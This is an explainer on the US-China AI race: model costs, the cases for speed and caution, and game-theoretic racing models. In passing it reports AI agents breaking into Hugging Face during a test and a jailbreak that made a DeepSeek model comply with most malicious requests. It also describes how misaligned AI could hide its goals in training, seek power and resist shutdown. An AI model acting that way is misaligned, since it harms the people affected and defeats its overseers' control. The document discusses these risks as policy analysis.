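# The US-China AI race: arguments for speed and caution, and the part played by espionage

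## The two rivals and what they compete for

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat their position in AI as a matter of national strength, and American officials routinely describe the competition as a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank's China centre, opens with clips of two such officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States an "AI superpower" with China well behind, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns that the country cannot lose "the AI arms race". The rivalry now comes up in arguments about how long a company should test a model before releasing it, who may buy advanced chips, and how much researchers should publish. Some people cite it as a reason to move faster with fewer restraints, while others cite it as a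 reason for care because they believe haste endangers both countries.

### What a frontier model is made of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. RAND, an American research organisation, counts a model as frontier if it matched or exceeded the most advanced models when it was developed. That standard rises as the field advances, so the frontier models of 2023 are now well behind the most advanced ones.

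An AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones until the model meets their specifications, which takes less computing but a great deal of human labour. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run the model.

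Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, is the largest input. The others are data, researchers and energy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 100,000 chips running continuously for more than three months. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, or roughly a thousandfold in eight years.

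*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts computing hardware at 47–65% of the cost of developing a leading model and energy at only 2–6%, with research staff accounting for most of the remainder. Energy matters more than its share of the cost suggests, because electricity is harder to get than to pay for. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told Brookings that the industry now sizes its data centres by their power supply, and that new American power sources wait a long time for a grid connection. China has more spare power capacity and is adding more. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power used by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's use.

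Copying a trained model costs very little compared with training one. The weights fit on a few disk drives, and anyone who has a copy avoids the whole cost of training. Sella Nevo of RAND, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, called the weights a "unique culmination of many different costly prerequisites". But serving a model to millions of users also takes a lot of compute, so a country short of chips benefits less from a copy.

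A rival can also save money without obtaining a model's weights. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on work such as experiments, generating artificial data and basic research. A follower who knows which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments. If followers do this, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute spending. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax but 12.3% at another, Z.ai, and Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

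Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one to pass on some of the stronger model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself move anyone past the frontier.

### Companies and governments

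A few private companies build the American frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five combined probably used less than half.

The US government buys AI services, restricts exports and promotes the industry, but does not build frontier models of its own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account of the industry's lobbying, lists examples of each: a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 with Scale AI, a data company; export controls on advanced chips, which limit their sale abroad; and a 2025 plan to remove regulation and speed up the building of data centres. The same people have often worked for both the government and the companies it deals with. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology appointees,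 was previously a managing director at Scale AI.

China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax. Some of them work on budgets that would look tiny in California. By Denain and Wu's figures OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over twelve-month periods that partly overlap with it. (Both are small firms. Alibaba is not, and the comparison would look different with it included.)

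Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of such models usually keep back the training data and code, so users do not get everything they would need to rebuild the model. Edelman's comparison for Brookings, in which a closed model is like going to a restaurant and an open one gives the customer the recipe, is therefore a little generous. Users can adapt an open-weight model cheaply and keep their data on their own machines. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. American companies publish open-weight models as well, Meta for years and OpenAI again since August 2025, but keep their most capable ones closed.

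The Chinese state sets goals for the AI industry in published plans and requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their services with the internet regulator. It has not pooled the country's chips into one national project, which Transformer treats as a sign that the state is not leading a rush to build frontier AI.

### Four contests under one name

An official who says that America is winning or losing "the race" could mean any of at least four things, and a country may lead in one while trailing in another.

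Most talk in Silicon Valley is about building the most capable model. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental task a person can, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Being first matters enormously if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority for one state to impose its will on all others. That idea had supporters in Washington under President Biden. If no such advantage exists, the benefit of arriving six months early lasts roughly six months. The terms have lately become harder to follow because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had also agreed to the term.

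Spreading AI through the economy is a different goal. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and care less about who first reaches some threshold of general ability. When the goal is widespread use, a slightly weaker model can win on price. Edelman says American companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but do it anyway, at about 5% of the cost of American ones.

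The two countries also compete over military uses of AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, as defence contractors warned that the country quickest to bring the technology into war-fighting would win. The term "arms race" fits only this contest at all well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to reject the term for the competition as a whole. They reason that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, though the wider competition may well include an arms race in military applications.

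The last contest is over chips and standards, meaning whose hardware and software everyone else builds on. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Edelman cites 5G, the mobile-phone standard, as a warning. He says the United States rolled out the networks but ended up relying on hardware made elsewhere.

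These goals can require opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, because China could use them to build powerful models first. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most sought-after chips, calls such limits "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both say they want America to win, but Amodei is thinking of the most capable model and Nvidia of the hardware it runs on, so whether each is right about "the race" is a separate question.

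### Safety, security and national security

Safety, security and national security also need to be distinguished. Safety means keeping an AI system from causing harm through error, misuse or goals its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Security means protecting models, chips and research from theft, sabotage and spying. The intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, which Bengio and colleagues also mention, was a security failure. National security concerns the power and survival of a state. When Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in 2019 to urge technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI, he was making an argument about national security, not about whether the models were safe.

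The three overlap. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, that would be a security breach, a national security problem because of who the thieves were, and a safety problem once they removed the safeguards. But people also switch from one to another without saying so. Bessent wrote in 2026, in a post that Transformer quotes, that the real threat to AI safety lay in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He moves from safety to national power and takes for granted that American leadership produces safer systems. That may be true, but it needs an argument. Open-weight models show why the distinction is useful. Nobody needs to steal weights that anyone may download, but it still matters what people will do with the model.

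### Chronology

- **2017:** China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** On the day of President Trump's inauguration DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests.
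- **July 2025:** The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line declares a race for "global dominance".
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi met in Beijing and, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), agreed that their governments would hold talks on the subject.
- **September 2026:** At a three-day summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
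- **November 2026:** They met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, with disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In Shenzhen, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and, in the same remarks, said "we have to be careful" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026). The two statements reflect the main disagreement in this debate, which is whether having a rival makes caution too risky or more necessary. Suppose an American company finds that its new model behaves in ways its engineers cannot explain, and that understanding why would take half a year. One view is that the company cannot wait, because a Chinese developer may catch up in that time, and the world would then depend on what that developer and its government chose to do. The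 other view is that the rivalry makes the delay important, because each side's hurry gives the other a reason to hurry, and a serious failure in either country's systems could harm both. Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts: how long the American lead is, what China is trying to build, how quickly copying shrinks a lead, and whether either government would respond to restraint with restraint.

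## The case for speed: staying ahead protects the country and buys time

Most people who want the United States to move fast on AI start from similar premises. They believe that very capable AI may give whoever has it first a decisive strategic advantage, that someone will build it whatever any one company or country decides, and that free societies will be worse off if China gets there first than if America does. They conclude that the United States has to stay ahead, and that restraint makes it less secure when it slows it down. They still disagree about what the lead is for. Some want to win outright, some want extra time to make AI safe, and others want protection against attacks by Chinese models.

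### How a lead of months could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning about decisive advantage from the writings of people who hold this view. In their account, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress no longer depends on how many good researchers a company can hire, and it speeds up sharply. The leading country then applies its AI to weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It then uses, or threatens to use, its military superiority to shut down every other AI programme.

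A lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage when AI progress accelerates. Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every year and one country is six months ahead. Its systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI-run research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had this kind of acceleration in mind when he wrote in June 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons.

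Turning AI capability into military power takes more than a better model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a drone force also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, a view that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report but do not fully share in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. But the case for speed rests only on the premise that AI *may* bring a decisive advantage, and even a one-in-ten chance of permanent subordination to a rival would be worth guarding against.

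### Why it matters who leads

The argument that "someone will build it" is in practice a claim about China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But if only two countries can build it, the outcome is less inevitable than the argument suggests, because their governments can in principle agree to hold back. Whether someone will build it then depends on what China wants and whether such an agreement would last.

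One argument against a Chinese lead is that powerful AI may remove a limit on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic argues that this dependence has limited how far they could go. In Xinjiang, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

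Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a 2025 DeepSeek model with a common trick for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though it did not run the DeepSeek test. These figures also don't show how Beijing would use a large advantage.

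An American lead could also endanger freedom. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. In the essay that Axios excerpted, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

### Winning outright

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the idea of a decisive advantage most literally. In 2024 it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, so the comparison makes sense only if AGI is something like a weapon.

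Vice President JD Vance made the case for dominance to other governments at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, telling them that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The AI Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That claim is about market size and could be true even if superintelligence never arrives. The plan's goal therefore differs from the Commission's, although both describe a race.

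Industry figures had been making similar arguments. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global domination "the single greatest risk of AI".

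On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports that he thought winning would help to address the risks. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

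About a week later he said the winner would gain a decisive global advantage, as Innocent (2026) reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. After meeting Xi that month, he remained reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His promise in Shenzhen in November to block "globalist regulation" is consistent with that reluctance.

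None of these statements explains what winning means, or how it would make a badly behaved model safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position that same September weekend, accepting the need for "some guardrails" but saying that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat".

### A reserve of time

Aschenbrenner also wanted America to win, but he feared a close race. Two evenly matched rivals, he wrote, would each feel "forced to throw any caution by the wayside". A leader with a comfortable margin could "cash in" some of it, for example by doing extra work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) when progress was fastest. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

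Amodei used to be closer to arguing for dominance, but has moved towards this position. In an October 2024 essay, he hoped that democracies could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that companies in democracies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Amadori and colleagues quote both passages. Amodei also thought DeepSeek's progress made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line that the interview newsletter ChinaTalk quoted to him. In *Paris AI Summit*, its statement on the meeting where Vance spoke, Anthropic also called for democracies to keep the lead, but gave equal weight to the risks of AI.

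By January 2026 Amodei was arguing in an essay that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shared his worries and, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls, but thought the essay essentially affirmed a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

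Amodei then made a more specific proposal for restraint. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. His geopolitical views changed less, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that he still pictured cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls.

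In September he asked the whole industry to slow the growth of capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July. He had not backed a slowdown in 2023 because, he said, studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now believes that current models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

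But according to Bauschard's account of the essay's passage on China, he argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies".

The size of the lead therefore limits how long American developers can slow down without losing it, and at present the lead looks too small. In May Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead, though it called such estimates uncertain, while Amodei wants a year or two. This is why he combines a slowdown at home with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The company believes those measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is roughly the time he wants.

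### Protection from a rival's models

In November 2026, Bessent gave a narrower reason for staying ahead. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

One argument for speed is that a defender with the stronger model can find the holes in its own software before an attacker with a weaker one does. There is some evidence for this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could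 have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

For this purpose, the lead only needs to be long enough for defenders to repair their systems. It does not help an organisation that never gets the model or never installs the fixes, and it offers little protection against criminals who use American models. The lead may not even have to be in model quality. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

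### Keeping the lead or spending it

The three purposes put different weight on the premises, and each also depends on something its supporters rarely spell out.

| | Winning outright | Reserve of time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may bring a decisive strategic advantage | Essential in the Commission's version, not in the Action Plan's | A smaller but serious advantage is enough | Not needed |
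| China will build it if America does not | Essential | Essential | It is enough that attackers have capable models |
| A Chinese lead is worse than an American one | Essential | Essential | Not needed |
| Unstated condition | The winner can stop others from catching up later | The leader slows down in time, and the time makes AI safer | Defenders get the better model first and use it |

Anyone who wants the US to win the race outright has to explain what happens afterwards. One reader of *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarized its message this way: if the US gets to powerful AI first, China can still develop the same capability later. The US must then stay ahead indefinitely, strike a deal, or be willing to use force.

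Bessent's and Amodei's arguments for staying ahead also conflict. Bessent's is a reason to keep the lead as protection, while Amodei's is a reason to use it for work on alignment, and every month America spends on alignment leaves it with a month less of protection.

The safety argument for speed fails if the leader never uses its lead to slow down. Suppose American companies are on course to reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30. If the Americans keep going at full speed, they arrive in month 24 and gain no time for alignment. If they use their whole lead, they arrive in month 30. Now suppose they sprint first, so that they could arrive in month 18 with a lead of a year. Using that whole lead still brings them to month 30, so the sprint has given the world no extra time. If they sprint and then fail to slow down, they reach the danger six months earlier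 than if they had not sprinted. Only delaying the Chinese date adds time, which is a reason to prefer export controls to speed.

One good reply is that a sprint gives the Americans twelve months, rather than six, to work with models close to the dangerous level. Those months matter most if Amodei is right that weaker models teach researchers little about alignment. But this reply assumes that the sprint doesn't change when China reaches that level. If Chinese developers learn by copying American models, an American sprint brings that date forward too, and a slowdown pushes it back. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that pacing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere as well, but admits that this is speculation.

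A country's lead also depends on more than one company. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its American competitors would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Amodei's plan takes this into account. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, but limits on the pace of development would need agreement across the industry. He says parts of this are legally difficult without government support.

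Ordinary safety rules would probably reduce America's lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. A deliberate slowdown would reduce the lead more, but Parrack thinks America could regain much of it. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Haste can also cause delays. By his account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

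These figures are rough, and they depend on America keeping its advantage in chips. Even so, they suggest that harm to national security is a weak objection to testing models before release, and a more serious objection to a pause of a year or more.

### Preventive war and a willing government

Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war to keep its rival from becoming too strong. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the American government would want a safety regime.

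Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the AI race would lead to a preventive war, though states have fought before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not eliminate the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to grow if one side's AI is visibly improving itself rapidly. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

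Aschenbrenner foresaw the problem. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wants Washington to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Bessent's account of the May 2026 summit gives this some support. He said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But accepting permanent inferiority would be much harder for Beijing than agreeing to talks while a few months behind, because it would have to trust a promise that Washington would soon have the power to break.

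Nuclear deterrence does not remove the difficulty. If Chinese nuclear missiles would still deter a United States armed with superintelligence, the American advantage is not decisive. If superintelligence would stop the missiles from being a deterrent, China has its strongest reason to act while they still work.

Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown within a day in September 2026, which mostly supports critics who doubt that Washington cares about alignment. Rendall and colleagues may still be slightly too harsh in describing "little concern". Amodei credits a June executive order with moving towards a greater role for government, and Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, but neither commits the government to giving up any of the US lead.

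The best reply from Aschenbrenner's side is that a negotiated slowdown would also need a government that cares about alignment, so government indifference is as much of a problem for advocates of caution. A later president who does care could use America's lead to make time for alignment work, but only if the country still has one. This reply works only if the government decides before AI can do AI research on its own, because after that a six-month lead might be all the time available. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act.

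## The case for caution: racing raises the danger for both sides

Many people who argue for caution accept most of the speed camp's premises, including that superintelligence may bring a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States would suffer if China alone had it. But they dispute that racing makes either country safer. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival may win the race, that the competition may lead to war, and that people may lose control of the technology. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new and threatens the winner as much as the loser.

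### Losing the race, starting a war, losing control

At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent is at the starting line, but if both are at the starting line, they should call the race off if they can. Amodei took DeepSeek's R1 as a reason for tighter export controls, but Goldstein and Salib conclude from it that the closer the two countries are in the race, the more each gains from a truce.

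They also consider that an AI race may have momentum, with each step ahead worth more than the last. A country already well ahead should then push harder. When the two countries are nearly tied, though, the first steps are worth little and the rival can match them. This is a good argument against racing when the two are close, but it gives a country with a large lead much less reason to stop.

Winning the race may also bring less than supporters of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as a staircase of capability levels. An AI at level 30 might defeat a country whose best system is at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. The leader would need a wide gap, and a rival that sees the gap growing can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

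A race could also lead to war in ways other than a deliberate strike on a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may help a country find its enemy's submarines and missile launchers. If the enemy believed this, even wrongly, it would be under pressure to launch early.

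None of this is certain. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could improve decisions in a crisis or help to monitor arms agreements. But they argue that a race brings the weapons before the procedures for managing them, which the superpowers took decades to develop during the Cold War.

Developers would lose control of an AI system if it pursued goals they did not intend and they could no longer stop it. They train a system by rewarding what it does, without knowing why it does it, so a system with the wrong goals can behave well in training. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to seek them and to resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at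 50% or higher.

A race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for alignment work and takes staff and computing power away from it. It also encourages secrecy. When several developers compete, the least careful one can set the level of risk for everyone.

Advocates of speed answer part of this by arguing that researchers need advanced models in order to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is the most advanced for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful if the race keeps the developer from stopping when a model proves unsafe.

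Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers. A system that does exactly what its owner wants could help that owner seize power, and it would not remove a rival's motive for preventive war. It also would not stop people from handing more and more decisions to machines to keep up with competitors. Laws, treaties and institutions have to deal with these problems, and faster AI development does not make them work faster.

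### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the speed camp's own premises. The title refers to proposals for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, like the one made by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. They argue that such a project makes sense only if superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they conclude that if both are true, a state would have to survive three dangers to win the race.

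The first danger is preventive war, since a rational China would treat an American project as a threat to its existence. America could avoid this in only three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either.
- America might keep its progress secret. That would be very hard, because a project of this size needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and a long supply chain.
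- China might expect to win and therefore see no need to attack. But then the race would be close, and America would not have the spare time that is supposed to make it safe.

Spying leaves the leader worse off whether or not it succeeds. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the United States gains little by moving faster, but if it can't, force becomes China's main way to avoid defeat.

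The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control is also more likely if AI can give one state a decisive advantage. Slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so such an advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

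The third danger is to the political system that the race was meant to protect. Whoever controlled the American AI system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans as over foreign states. A race would also require building it quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

The trap argument is strongest against the Commission's proposal, which relies on both assumptions. It is much weaker against Bessent's case for a defensive lead or the AI Action Plan's case for setting standards, since neither requires a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

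The assumption that states are rational and well informed is also doubtful. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to start a preventive war, but also little reason to race, which weakens the claim that America must hurry because China is hurrying.

### A race in which both sides cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016), gives a mathematical version of the claim that competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability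 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The race also depends on μ, which measures how much ability matters relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race and cutting corners gains little, but when μ is small a careless team can easily beat a more able one.

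In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, where neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has a 50% chance of a safe win if both choose complete safety. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning safely rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or 53.6%. Cutting corners has improved that team's chance of a safe win, and the other team has the same incentive.

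To find where this stops, consider a very small further cut, ε, from a level s that both teams share. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/2. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

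With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. If one team cut its safety level to 0.4, for example, its chance of a safe win would fall from 25% to 23.8%. Each team had a 50% chance of a safe win when both were careful, so competition has halved that chance without giving either team an advantage.

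When the teams are less hostile, at e = 0.5, the formula gives s = 1, so both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

In this version of the model, adding teams increases the danger. With n teams the safety level is μ/(en), so five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2 and face an 80% chance of disaster. The number of teams matters for the US and China because each country has several competing companies, and an agreement between the governments would not by itself end the competition inside each country.

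The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China. The model also assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, that the race has only one round, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But it does show that teams that dislike disaster and calculate correctly can still reach an outcome that all of them would have made sacrifices to avoid.

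### When rivals know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what happened when they let the teams learn more. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The risk in both columns is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. It no longer falls to zero once teams know their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must keep its safety level low enough that the second team has no reason to try to overtake it by cutting safety further. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a leader that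 is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

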